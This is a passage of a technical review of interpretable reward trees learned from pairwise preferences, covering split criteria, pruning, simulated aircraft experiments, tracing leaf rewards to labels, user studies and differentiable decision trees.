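| 5 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.224 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 3, 3, 0 | 0.228 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.302 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 4, 3, 3 | 0.338 | 1 |

The split at 5 is the best under both criteria, though it ties with 3.5 under the 0-1 loss, and the published pseudocode gives no rule for breaking such ties. The two criteria rank the other thresholds differently. A threshold of 3.5 gets every label right but ranks fourth by squared error, while 6.5 has almost the same squared error as 5 but leaves A and B tied.

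After the split at 5, the tree predicts every label correctly, so the new procedure stops with two leaves. The variance criterion can keep splitting, and its best next split separates the distances below 2.5 and lowers the squared error to 0.200. Further splits keep lowering the error until it reaches 0.167 with seven leaves. The predicted returns of A, B and C are then 0.463, 0 and −0.463. These are closer to the return estimates than the two-leaf tree's predictions, but the five extra leaves don't correct any labels.

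The new criterion, the 0-1 loss, takes more computation than the variance criterion because it depends on whole trajectories and the labels that connect them. The variance criterion needs only running totals for the leaf being divided. With about 120,000 candidates and 1,000 labels, a simple program might check 120 million predictions to choose the first test. Equal credit keeps the work manageable because each candidate changes the rewards in only one part of the tree.

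### Near misses and dead ends

The 0-1 loss ignores the size of an error. A split that nearly closes a large gap between the predicted returns of a wrongly ordered pair scores no better than one that leaves the gap unchanged. The negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model would reward such partial progress, and Bewley and colleagues tried it as a third criterion. They found that it took far more computation and was prone to overfitting, though they give no figures. It probably overfits because the likelihood improves whenever the gap in a correctly ordered pair widens, so there is nearly always another split that improves it.

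Choosing splits by counting errors can also stop the growth too early. Suppose an aircraft should have its flaps down in slow flight and up in fast flight. One run has a slow step with flaps down and a fast step with flaps up, and the other has the opposite flap setting at each speed. The judge prefers the first run. A test of speed puts one step from each run into each leaf, so equal credit gives both leaves the same reward and the runs tie. A test of the flaps has the same result. Testing speed and then flaps would separate the runs, but the tree stops growing before the second test because neither test alone corrects a label.

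The first test wouldn't improve the variance criterion either, since it leaves the squared error unchanged. But Bewley and Lecue's pseudocode keeps adding splits, even useless ones, until the tree has 100 leaves, and only then prunes those that don't help, so it could find the right pair of tests by chance. Real recordings are rarely this symmetrical, but weaker versions of the problem are plausible wherever two features matter only in combination. Bewley and colleagues list finding better alternatives to choosing one split at a time as future work.

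### Pruning and the price of a leaf

Once the tree has stopped growing, pruning removes its tests one at a time. Removing a test merges two leaves into one, whose reward is the average share of all the steps it now contains. At each stage the procedure removes the test whose loss leaves the fewest wrong labels, and it continues until only a single leaf remains. This produces a sequence of smaller and smaller trees, from which it picks the one with the lowest value of

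$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} + \alpha L,$$

where $L$ is the number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each leaf. The aircraft experiments use $\alpha = 0.005$.

Pruning can shrink the tree even if the penalty is zero, because removing a test can lower the 0-1 loss. Merging two leaves changes the predicted returns of all the trajectories that pass through them, which may put a misjudged pair in the right order. A test that corrected several labels when the tree was small may do nothing, or even cause errors, once later tests are added. In an ordinary regression tree, by contrast, an extra test never increases the squared error on the training data, so pruning can't improve the fit when there is no penalty.

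The papers leave unclear whether the 0-1 loss is a count or a fraction, which affects how strong the penalty is. Their formula defines the loss as the number of mispredicted labels, but their plots show it as a fraction, with random guessing at 0.5. The fraction is the more sensible reading, because a penalty of 0.005 per leaf would do little to keep trees small if the loss were a count. Even 100 leaves would add only as much as half a mispredicted label. With a fraction, an extra leaf has to correct more than five labels out of 1,000 to reduce the total of loss and penalty. A tree with 100 leaves would then incur a penalty of 0.5, which is the difference between random guessing and perfect prediction.

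On this reading, the penalty for adding leaves is easiest to offset at the start of a run. With 100 labels, each label counts for 0.01, so predicting one more label correctly offsets the penalty for two leaves. Offsetting the penalty for a single leaf takes one label at 200 labels and five at 1,000. Small datasets therefore get the weakest protection against leaves that fit a single mistaken label.

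Bewley and colleagues prune both to make the tree readable and to avoid causal confusion, which Tien and colleagues had found more likely in higher-capacity reward models. They chose the pruning penalty by informal search and used the same one for all three tasks. Because it gave acceptable results without much tuning, they conclude that the method is generally insensitive to such settings. This argument is weak because they report no results for other penalties. They also suggest that choosing the penalty separately for each task might improve performance, and Bewley and Lecue had found their own trees sometimes quite sensitive to it.

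### A new tree after every run

In the aircraft experiments, the reward changes while the agent learns. The agent flies one run, the oracle compares it with about five earlier ones, and the procedure builds a new tree for the agent's next run. Bewley and Lecue had started each update from the existing tree. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked the tree into poor early choices, so they regrow it from a single leaf each time.

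The older pseudocode shows how this can happen. It adds new splits to the current tree and then prunes by undoing the most recent split first, so it removes the oldest split last. In the aircraft experiments the first label arrives with the second run, so the test at the top of the tree might be based on one comparison between two clumsy flights. Later labels could change everything below that test, but pruning could remove the test only by reducing the tree to a single leaf.

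Regrowing the tree from scratch lets every label influence the first test. But it discards the step-by-step history of splits and merges, which Bewley and Lecue had presented as a tool for monitoring and debugging because a reader could follow how each leaf came about. The tree's structure may also change abruptly between two runs. Bewley and colleagues report that the tests nonetheless tend to stabilise, because a few new labels make little difference to a large preference graph.

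### Three flying tasks

In all three tasks, the agent flies a simulated jet relative to another jet and decides what to do about once a second. In Follow, it has to turn round and join a jet flying in a straight line. In Chase, it has to stay above a safe altitude while pursuing a jet that manoeuvres at random. In Land, it approaches a runway, and the other jet marks the ideal landing position.

The oracle's reward for Follow has three terms:

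$$R = -(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{up error}),$$

where the closing speed is negative when the jets are getting nearer and the up error is the angle between their upward axes. Chase has four terms. Land has fifteen, which cover matters such as engine thrust, g-force and touching the ground before the runway. The learner receives 30 features and has to discover which of them matter.

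Bewley and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times for each task and type of reward, using 1,000 error-free labels on 200 trajectories each time. The neural network's runs used the same kind of agent, number of labels and way of choosing pairs.

The agent, a planner called PETS, uses a model of how the aircraft responds to the controls, which the researchers trained beforehand on 100,000 random steps. At each decision, it simulates 20 sequences of ten actions, keeps the five with the highest total reward, samples new sequences close to those, and repeats this ten times. It then carries out the first action and plans again. When the reward tree changes, the agent can use the new rewards immediately, because the aircraft model doesn't depend on them.

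Bewley and Lecue had used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy directly from rewards. On Follow, it needed about 50,000 episodes to match PETS's performance after 200, and the process took nine hours instead of 25 to 60 minutes. A person giving the labels would have spent most of those nine hours waiting.

To score the agents, Bewley and colleagues define the oracle regret ratio. Let $G_{\text{learned}}$ be the typical true return of agents that plan with the learned reward, $G_{\text{oracle}}$ that of agents that plan with the true reward, and $G_{\text{random}}$ that of agents that act at random. Then

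$$\text{oracle regret ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{oracle}} - G_{\text{random}}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the learned reward is as useful to the agent as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. If the true reward led to a return of −400 and random actions to −1,400, a learned reward that led to −520 would have a ratio of 0.12.

### Trees against neural networks

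The table gives the median ratio over the ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, 0-1 loss | Tree, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | .000 (−.010) | .120 (.057) | .284 (.158) |
| Chase | −.030 (−.051) | .040 (−.011) | .126 (.065) |
| Land | .014 (−.030) | .050 (.011) | .062 (.010) |

The networks have the best median on every task, followed by the trees grown with the 0-1 loss. Compared with the variance criterion, the 0-1 loss cuts the median ratio by more than half on Follow and by about two thirds on Chase. On Land the improvement is small, and the variance criterion produced the best single tree by a margin of 0.001.

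Some of the ratios are negative, meaning that agents earned more true reward by planning with a learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may give better guidance along the way. This is possible because PETS plans only ten steps ahead and tries few action sequences, so it doesn't find the best flight even with the true reward. A ratio of 0 therefore means only that an agent did as well as PETS does with the true reward.

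Both kinds of tree ended with about 20 leaves. The variance trees grew quickly at first and then levelled off or shrank, while the trees built with the new criterion grew more gradually. Bewley and colleagues take this as a sign that the new criterion is less likely to overfit when there are few labels.

They also plotted 500 flights for the best repeat of each kind. On Follow, flights with the 0-1 tree were almost indistinguishable from those with the network, although their ratios differed. (The 2022 text gives the 0-1 tree's ratio as 0.158, but the table lists it as 0.057 and gives 0.158 for the variance tree.) On Chase, the agent with the 0-1 tree broke the altitude limit in only eight of the 500 flights. Agents with variance trees made more visible mistakes. On Follow they sometimes failed to reach the other jet, and on Land they descended later and less smoothly.

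The network's advantage over the 0-1 tree shrinks from 0.120 on Follow to 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land, and the oracle's reward becomes more complicated in the same order. Bewley and colleagues therefore suspect that trees do relatively better when the true reward is less linear, though they say this needs more experiments. Trees are indeed at a particular disadvantage on Follow, where the reward changes smoothly with distance. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and three tasks are too few to establish a trend.

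The comparison also lacks a linear model. The true reward in Follow is a weighted sum of three of the 30 features, so a linear model could represent it exactly, and its three weights would be easier to read than a tree with 20 leaves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tree is the best readable model for that task.

### Better at the labels, worse in the air

On Follow and Land, the 0-1 trees predicted the labels more accurately than the neural networks, but the agents trained with them flew worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing the preferences and learning a good policy are different problems.

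The trees were predicting the same labels that had been used to grow them. The procedure chose every test to reduce errors on those labels, whereas the network minimised the negative log-likelihood. So the researchers also tested the rewards on 200 separate flights for each task, ranging from nearly optimal to barely better than random. The 0-1 trees' lead on the training labels didn't carry over to these flights, where the networks ordered the trajectories better than the trees in some cases and no better in others.

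A planner uses the sizes of the rewards, but the 0-1 loss depends only on the order of the returns. Suppose an agent is in a leaf that gives a reward of 1 per step, and it could cross a leaf that gives 0 for three steps to reach one that gives 2. Over ten steps, staying gives a return of 10 and crossing gives 14. If the best leaf gave 1.2 instead, crossing would give only 8.4, so the agent would stay. Both versions rank the three leaves in the same order, and both may agree with every label if no comparison depends on this trade-off.

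A tree also gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf. When all of the planner's simulated flights stay in one leaf, they get the same total reward, so the planner can't rank them. A network's reward usually varies with small changes in distance or angle, so it can still guide the agent. This may partly explain why the gap is widest on Follow, where any reduction in distance increases the true reward, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

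### Fewer labels, wrong labels and recent steps

A program's error-free labels are easier to learn from than a person's, so Bewley and colleagues made the data worse in four ways. They used fewer labels, used fewer trajectories, added mistakes to the labels, and made the program give more weight to the end of each flight. They compared the network with the 0-1 tree in each condition and repeated every test five times.

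Cutting either the labels or the trajectories to a quarter caused no major drop in performance, and using more than 1,000 labels or 200 trajectories helped little. With 250 labels for 200 trajectories, the average trajectory appears in only 2.5 comparisons, so many of the return estimates must be poor. These errors apparently do little harm because each leaf reward is an average over many trajectories, and some of the errors cancel.

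Performance also held up until about 20% of the labels were wrong. However, the mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which the oracle is most likely to be wrong about two flights of nearly equal quality. These mistakes do little harm because confusing two similar flights barely changes what the agent should do. A person who never notices the thrust setting would make consistent mistakes, sometimes about flights that differ greatly, and the 20% figure doesn't apply to those.

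The researchers also set the error rate using the separate test flights, which vary widely in quality. A trained agent's own flights are more alike, so the share of wrong labels during learning was probably higher than the nominal rate. In this respect, the trees may be more robust than that rate suggests.

The test that gives extra weight to recent steps imitates part of the peak-end effect. The oracle discounted the early part of each flight exponentially, while the tree still weighted all steps equally. Both kinds of reward still worked well despite this mismatch.

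The networks still outperformed the trees in most of these conditions, but their lead tended to narrow as the data got worse, except in ordering the test flights when labels contained mistakes. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust as networks and perhaps slightly more so. They regard the results as promising for work with real pilots, but no person gave a label in any of these experiments. The earlier survey is more direct evidence about human judges, and in it people's answers led to failure on two of four tasks.

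### Which change made the difference

The variance-tree column in the results does not represent the 2021 method. Several other parts of the procedure had changed by the time of the aircraft experiments, and both kinds of tree in those experiments appear to share the changes.

| Part of the procedure | 2021 | 2022 | Published comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return estimates | Thurstone Case V | Bradley-Terry | None, only a remark that it matters little |
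| Pairs for the judge | Favour high optimistic scores | Random | None |
| Start of growth | Existing tree | Single leaf | None, only a remark about lock-in |
| Choice of tests | Variance | 0-1 loss | Three tasks, ten repeats each |
| Order of pruning | Latest split first | Fewest wrong labels | None |
| Choice of final tree | Squared error on labels, plus penalty | 0-1 loss, plus penalty | None |
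| Agent | Soft actor-critic | PETS | Follow only |

There are controlled comparisons only for the choice of tests and the choice of agent, and the agent comparison covers a single task. The trees grown with the two criteria also differ in their recordings as well as their tests, because each agent generates its own recordings. A better early tree leads to better flights, and comparisons between better flights improve the later trees. The table of ratios measures this whole cycle, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if both criteria had the same fixed recordings.

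The advantage may also depend on the agent. When Bewley and colleagues used soft actor-critic on Follow, the variance tree seemed to perform best of the three rewards in short training runs and worst in long ones. They did not have time to check this on the other tasks.

### Splitting on the comparisons themselves

Both criteria still rely on return estimates, since even the 0-1 loss uses them to set the leaf rewards. The 2025 paper *DT-PBO* avoids estimating returns in a simpler problem, where people compare single items, such as designs, instead of trajectories. Each item falls into exactly one leaf.

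For a candidate split, let $Z_k$ be 1 if the winner of comparison $k$ lies above the threshold and the loser below it, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both lie on the same side. The method picks the split with the highest consistency score,

$$\hat S = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} Z_k\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons whose two items both lie in the part of the tree that is being divided. The score is 1 if the split separates every winner from every loser.

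The running example becomes a problem of this kind if we reduce each trajectory to its final distance, which is 1 for A, 3 for B and 7 for C. A split at 2 separates A from B and C, so two of the three comparisons are consistent and the score is 2/3. The method then sets these two comparisons aside and continues with the one between B and C, which a split at 5 separates with a score of 1. No comparisons remain, so growth ends with three leaves and no pruning.

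This score treats ties differently from the 0-1 loss, which counts them as errors. Suppose one split of 100 comparisons orders 60 correctly and 30 incorrectly and leaves 10 tied, while another orders 50 correctly and 5 incorrectly and leaves 45 tied. The 0-1 loss favours the first split, which has 40 errors to the second's 50. The consistency score favours the second, which scores 0.45 to the first's 0.30. The second split may well be the better start, because later tests can still separate tied items. The same argument applies to reward trees, because all trajectories of equal length are tied before the first split there too.

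Setting comparisons aside keeps the tree small but leaves less evidence for tests lower in the tree. *DT-PBO* bounds the difference between a score and its true value. With 1,000 candidate splits and 1,000 independent comparisons, all the scores are within 0.15 of their true values with 95% probability. With only 100 comparisons, the bound widens to 0.46, which is too loose to distinguish a good split from one that scored well by chance. *DT-PBO* presents the bound as motivation for the score, not as a guarantee that the method picks the right split.

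Once the tree is complete, the method fits all the leaf values together, using every comparison and a penalty on large values. TrueSkill slowed the tree's growth in the 2021 experiments, but this joint fit doesn't, because the consistency score doesn't depend on leaf values. On eight benchmark functions, the method found people's simulated favourites about as efficiently as Gaussian processes, a standard but less readable model.

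The score would have to change to apply to trajectories, because a trajectory usually has steps on both sides of a threshold. One could instead check which trajectory in a pair has the larger share of its steps above the threshold, but *DT-PBO* doesn't test this.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tree to guide a search among designs with conflicting goals. The search found the most preferred design more successfully with this tree than with a Gaussian process or an earlier kind of decision tree, though the average design in its final set was slightly worse. The earlier tree learned from the differences between two items' features. According to Quadt and colleagues, this assumes that a given difference matters equally whatever the features' values, and it shows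 why one item beats another but not which items are best overall.

RF-EMOA, a method from 2025, replaces the earlier tree with a random forest, a collection of many trees whose predictions are combined. The spread of those predictions measures uncertainty, which helps to choose the next comparison. But anyone who wants to understand the learned preferences then has to read many trees instead of one.

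## Reading a reward tree and tracing it to the labels

Regret ratios measure how well an agent flies with a reward tree, but not what a person can learn by reading one. To explore what a reader can learn, Bewley and colleagues examined a 17-leaf tree from the Chase task, in which a jet pursues another that manoeuvres at random. They picked this tree because it had the lowest regret of the ten repeats, so a typical tree from the same procedure would probably match the true reward less well.

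### The tree beside the true reward

An oracle gave the labels, so a reader can compare the tree's tests with the formula behind them.

| True reward for each step | What the tree does |
|---|---|
| Subtracts 100 below an altitude of 50 | Tests altitude at 50 and gives a low reward below it |
| Subtracts the deviation from a distance of 20 | Tests distance, but never below 43.3 |
| Subtracts 10 times the line-of-sight error | Gives higher rewards for smaller errors |
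| Subtracts 5 times the roll angle | Tests roll in a broadly sensible way |
| Ignores everything else | Also tests other features, such as closing speed |

The tree includes the altitude limit, the most important rule for safety, which is why the agent so rarely flew too low.

The tree doesn't capture the ideal distance. It has no distance test below 43.3, so it gives the same reward at 20 as at 40 when the results of all its other tests are the same, although the true reward differs by 20. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few labels depended on this difference and that choosing the pairs more actively might have helped. In one flight they describe, the agent was still more than 43.3 away after 16 of its 20 steps. Flights like that provide little evidence about which close distance is best.

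A single test also can't isolate a target in the middle of a range. If the target distance is 20, distances of 10 and 30 are equally bad, so a test at 20 would leave a similar mix of good and bad steps on each side. To single out distances near 20, the tree needs one test below 20 and another above it.

The true reward in Chase doesn't depend on closing speed, but the tree gives a penalty when the jets move apart. Bewley and colleagues see this as a sign of causal confusion, though they think it may help by rewarding the agent for approaching before it arrives. That would fit the tree's slightly negative regret. But at short range, the same penalty could discourage the agent from backing off to the ideal distance.

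They also compared the two rewards at every timestep of the 200 training flights and found a correlation of 0.903, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The tree's 17 reward values therefore account for about 82% of the variation in the true reward. This is a good fit for such a small model, but they used these same flights to grow the tree. Correlation also depends mostly on large differences. Distinguishing a distance of 100 from one of 40 improves it more than distinguishing 40 from 20, so a tree can score well without finding the ideal distance.

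In the plot behind this figure, most leaves contain steps with similar true rewards, but the fit is poor at leaf 16, where the true rewards range widely and include several very low values. Bewley and colleagues think another altitude test might separate these low-reward steps from the rest. If so, the tree applies the altitude limit only in some regions, and a reader has to follow the whole path to a leaf to know whether the limit applies there.

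### From a leaf reward to 49 labels

Bewley and colleagues then asked why leaf 1, which covers flight below the altitude limit, has a much lower reward than its sibling, the leaf that shares its last test. The explanation runs backwards through the stages of the method:

1. Leaf 1 contains 30 timesteps from four flights.
2. Each timestep carries one twentieth of its flight's return estimate, and the leaf reward is the average of the 30 shares.
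3. The four return estimates come from the preference graph. In 49 labels, the oracle compared a flight that visits leaf 1 with one that visits the sibling. It preferred the flight that stayed out of leaf 1 every time.

A reader can also look up individual labels. The oracle preferred flight 28 to flights 18 and 48, flight 43 to flight 21, and flight 56 to flight 47. The four less preferred flights must be the four in leaf 1. All of them come from the first 50 of the 200 flights, so this leaf's reward is based only on what the agent did early in training.

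The 49 labels are weaker evidence about altitude than their number suggests. Given how the procedure pairs flights, we would expect these four flights to appear in about 58 labels, so the 49 are most of their comparisons. They mainly show that four early flights nearly always lost, and those flights may have had other faults. The wins of flights 43 and 56 are more informative, because both had low return estimates and still beat a flight that went too low. Here the formula confirms that altitude mattered, with a penalty of 100 per step. If a pilot had given the labels, a reader would have to ask the pilot whether altitude mattered.

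### What a joint fit would break

The tree's tests alone determine which timesteps belong to a leaf, so this link holds under any rule for setting rewards. Tracing a leaf's reward to a few return estimates, however, depends on equal credit.

The running example shows the difference, because trajectory C never enters the near leaf. Under both equal credit and joint least squares, each leaf reward is a weighted sum of the return estimates:

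| Leaf reward | Method | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Equal credit | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Near | Joint least squares | 0.250 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Far | Equal credit | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.143 |
| Far | Joint least squares | −0.036 | 0.054 | 0.232 |

Under equal credit, a trajectory that never visits a leaf has no weight in that leaf's reward. If a reader learns that one recording in leaf 1 was faulty, they can drop its steps and average the rest by hand, keeping the other estimates fixed.

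Under joint least squares, a higher estimate for C lowers the near reward, even though C was never near. The weights are still exact, but in the Chase tree each leaf reward could depend on all 200 flights, with both positive and negative weights. A reader couldn't check those weights by looking at the leaf. Logistic regression and TrueSkill are even harder to trace, because their leaf rewards aren't weighted sums of anything fixed in advance.

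The last link, from return estimates to labels, depends on the model of preferences but not on the credit rule. Case V estimates are linear in the strengths of the labels, so the near reward of 0.128 in the example is the exact sum of contributions from the three labels: 0.021 from A over B, 0.064 from A over C and 0.043 from B over C. The two comparisons with C contribute more than four fifths of the reward, even though C never entered the near leaf. Equal credit leaves C out of the leaf's average, but the labels involving C still affect the return estimates being averaged.

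The Chase tree uses Bradley-Terry estimates, which can't be divided up in this way, so the leaf reward can't be recalculated from the 49 labels. The labels are a selection of relevant evidence, which is why Bewley and colleagues call them a "proximal explanation". The trace also leaves out how the labels determined the tree's tests. With different labels, leaf 1 might not exist.

### A leaf with one timestep

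Leaf 13 contains a single timestep, from flight 77. That flight had the eighth-highest true return of the 200, but at that timestep the other jet was more than 73 away, which carries a penalty of at least 53 under the true reward. Equal credit gives the leaf one twentieth of flight 77's return estimate, and the leaf has no timesteps from worse flights to lower the average.

A leaf's box can be much larger than the area its recorded steps occupy. If an agent spent a whole flight anywhere in leaf 13's box, its predicted return would equal the return estimate of flight 77, even though that prediction is based on a single recorded step.

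The pruning penalty doesn't prevent such leaves because it depends only on the number of leaves, not on how much data each one holds. The published pseudocode doesn't set a minimum amount of data per leaf either. Regression trees commonly use a minimum number of timesteps as a safeguard, but a minimum number of trajectories would suit a reward tree better, since all timesteps in a trajectory have the same estimate. Even leaf 1 has data from only four trajectories. Printing the number of trajectories beside each reward would at least let readers see which rewards to distrust.

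Bewley and colleagues see it as a strength of the method that they could locate the source of this error so precisely. But they noticed the error by plotting the tree's rewards against the true rewards, which aren't available when the labels come from a person. Without that plot, someone reading the tree would have to notice that a high reward far from the target makes no sense, or that the leaf held only one step.

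### An account of one flight

A reader can also use the tree to explain the score of a single flight. Bewley and colleagues chose flight 191, one of the few that went below the altitude limit. Its 20 timesteps pass through leaves 16, 15, 11 and 7. The reward rises gradually over the first 16 timesteps, as the distance falls to between 43.3 and 73, then drops sharply when the altitude falls below 50. The true rewards follow the same pattern.

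A short text, laid out like a nested computer program, lists the tests that apply at each step and how they change the reward. It can be short because the reward changes only when the flight moves to another leaf, and the test that caused the move is the reason for the change. A network's reward can change slightly at every step, and each change can depend on all 30 features.

The text is meant for someone like a trainee pilot who wants to know where a flight went wrong. For flight 191, the answer is clear and correct. But the feedback is limited by the quality of the tree. A trainee who stayed 40 away when the ideal was 20 would get no feedback on the error, because the tree has no test that separates the two distances. The text also explains only the score, not why the agent descended.

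### Four kinds of readability

The Chase analysis is an illustration by the method's designers, who selected the one tree it uses. "Readable" can mean at least four things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Kind of readability | Evidence from the aircraft experiments |
|---|---|
| Few leaves | Measured in every run: about 20 at the end |
| Meaningful features | Engineers helped choose them, but no readers tested them |
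| Stable tests when the tree is refitted | A remark that they tend to settle, without figures |
| People can predict the agent's behaviour | None |

In a test related to stability, Bewley and colleagues compared how all the learned rewards, from trees and networks, ranked the same separate set of flights. On two of the three tasks, the rankings from repeated runs of the trees agreed with one another about as much as those from repeated runs of the networks. On the third task, Follow, the networks agreed unusually closely.

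Trees that rank flights alike can have quite different tests. For example, the 30 features include both the distance between the jets and their horizontal distance, which are nearly the same when the jets fly at similar altitudes. One tree might test the first and another the second, so a reader who had learned to use one tree would have to start again with the other. Measuring how much the trees differ would require comparing their tests, preferably between trees grown from almost identical labels.

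Bewley and colleagues also have only anecdotal support for their view that positive rewards are easier to read.

### Studies with people

People's ability to predict an agent's behaviour is the hardest of the four to measure, but researchers have measured it for other kinds of explanation. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviews experiments in which people predicted an agent's actions, described its approach in their own words or picked its best trajectory. Some studies also asked people to rate how helpful an explanation was, which is easier but doesn't show whether they understood it.

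*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports two studies, with 147 and 50 participants, in which people saw explanations of an agent's behaviour in four situations and then judged which of two parts of the reward the agent preferred. This task would suit a reward tree well, because a similar study could show people the tree and ask which of two leaves the agent would try to reach.

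There appears to be no such study of reward trees. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (January 2024), lists thorough user evaluations in real-world settings as future work. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward while varying its number of features. With more features, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload. When the reward was complex, simplified versions reduced the workload and helped people understand the reward better than any other method except direct information.

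If these results carry over, showing people the whole tree should work but tire them, and the number of different features may matter as much as the number of leaves. Bewley and colleagues' analysis suggests a simplified version. To trace leaf 1, they isolated the top part of the tree, which tests only distance and altitude and fits on a two-dimensional plot. Nobody has checked whether readers do better with such a plot than with all 17 leaves.

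Seeing rewards can help people find faults in an agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 participants understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. Eight participants pointed out a particular bug, and all eight were among those shown bars of how much reward of each type the agent expected. But overall understanding improved significantly only when participants saw both the bars and maps of what the agent was attending to, so a printed reward tree may not be enough on its own to explain an agent.

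*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared decision trees with several other kinds of explanation, such as natural language and counterfactuals (accounts of how things could have gone differently). It highlights the benefits of counterfactuals, but it examined how people work with agents, so it provides little evidence about trees as reward functions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not and asked them to identify why an agent had failed. Those explanations came from a model of the agent's surroundings, not from its reward.

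Two studies from 2026 are closer to reward learning, although both used linear rewards. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a mug across a table. The robot's learned reward handled one feature badly, such as the distance to a laptop. Before giving new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot act on its current reward, or read a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about.

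| Guidance before the demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Naming the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Watching the robot was no better than no guidance, so seeing an agent's behaviour didn't help people find the gap in its reward. This supports the case for a reward that people can read. However, the gain from the explanation was small on a scale where 1 is the whole range of rewards among the test trajectories. The explanation may not account for all of that gain, because the learner also gave extra weight to the named feature in that condition. The explanation also always named the right feature, which someone reading a tree has to find.

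Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried the same idea with preferences. Twelve people compared pairs of simulated trajectories, ten pairs for each task. When the robot first named the feature it was uncertain about, their answers produced a more accurate reward. Participants also found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they didn't significantly prefer this version, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. One was unsure how much to prioritize that feature over the others.

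In simulations with one neglected feature, accuracy peaked after a few questions about a single feature and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

A reward tree could supply the same kind of prompt. The Chase tree has no distance test below 43.3. A reader who noticed this could show the judge pairs of flights that differ mainly at close range and ask the judge to pay particular attention to distance. Bewley and colleagues suggested more active questioning to address this gap, but neither they nor Merker and colleagues have tested whether people can find such gaps by reading a tree.

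## Trees trained end to end by gradient descent

Bewley and his co-authors built their trees in stages because gradient descent can't adjust a hard threshold. Kalra and Brown (2022), in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, made the thresholds soft, so a small change to a test changes the predicted returns only slightly. Gradient descent can then fit the tests and the leaf rewards together, directly to the preference labels, without first estimating returns or needing a rule to divide them up.

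The 2022 workshop paper tested this in two domains. Kalra and Brown presented a longer version at the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference, with experiments on CartPole, grids of handwritten digits and two Atari games.

### Soft tests and one loss

At test $i$, a timestep with features $\mathbf{x}$ goes left with probability

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

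The list $\mathbf{w}_i$ holds one weight for each feature, $b_i$ moves the boundary, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the test is. Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed this kind of test for classification in 2017. For the Atari games, Kalra and Brown put a convolutional layer, which detects small visual patterns across the screen, before the weighted sum. Every test takes the original input, not another test's output, so a reader can relate each test to the features or pixels.

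The designer fixes the size of the tree before training. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d-1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves, and nothing is grown or pruned. The probability $P_l(\mathbf{x})$ of reaching leaf $l$ is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the reward is the average of the leaf rewards weighted by these probabilities:

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_l P_l(\mathbf{x})\, r_l .$$

In a tree with one test, a step might go to a leaf worth 1 with probability 0.7 and to a leaf worth 0 with probability 0.3. The soft output is the step's expected reward, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The hard output is the reward of the most probable leaf, which is 1.

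To train the tree, Kalra and Brown add up the soft rewards of each trajectory and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry loss that Bewley and colleagues use for return estimates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(i,j)} \log\!\left(1+\exp(\hat G^i-\hat G^j)\right),$$

where the returns now come from the tree itself and $j$ is again the preferred trajectory of each pair.

In the running example, the hard test checked whether the distance to the goal was below 5. A soft version could send a step to the near leaf with probability $\sigma(5-\text{distance})$. With a near reward of 1 and a far reward of 0, the trajectories earn the following:

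| Trajectory | Soft reward at each step | Soft return | Hard return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.73, 0.95, 0.98 | 2.71 | 3 |
| B | 0.02, 0.27, 0.73, 0.88 | 1.90 | 2 |
| C | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 |

The three labels together have a loss of 0.620. If the threshold rises from 5 to 5.5, the hard returns stay the same, but the loss on the soft returns rises to 0.636. Gradient descent can use that difference to move the threshold back down.

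With a sharper test, B's step at distance 6 would provide a smaller gradient for adjusting the threshold. The step's near probability is 0.27 when $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.00005 when $\beta$ is 10, and moving the threshold slightly then has almost no effect on it.

The gradient also uses a form of equal credit. Each label pushes the rewards of all steps in the preferred trajectory up by the same amount, and those in the other down by that amount. But the push weakens as the tree's prediction approaches the label, and it largely cancels for steps that look alike in both trajectories. The result is closer to the joint fits of leaf rewards that Bewley and Lecue found too slow to repeat for every candidate split. Kalra and Brown avoid this repeated fitting because they never list candidate splits.

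### Two kinds of leaf

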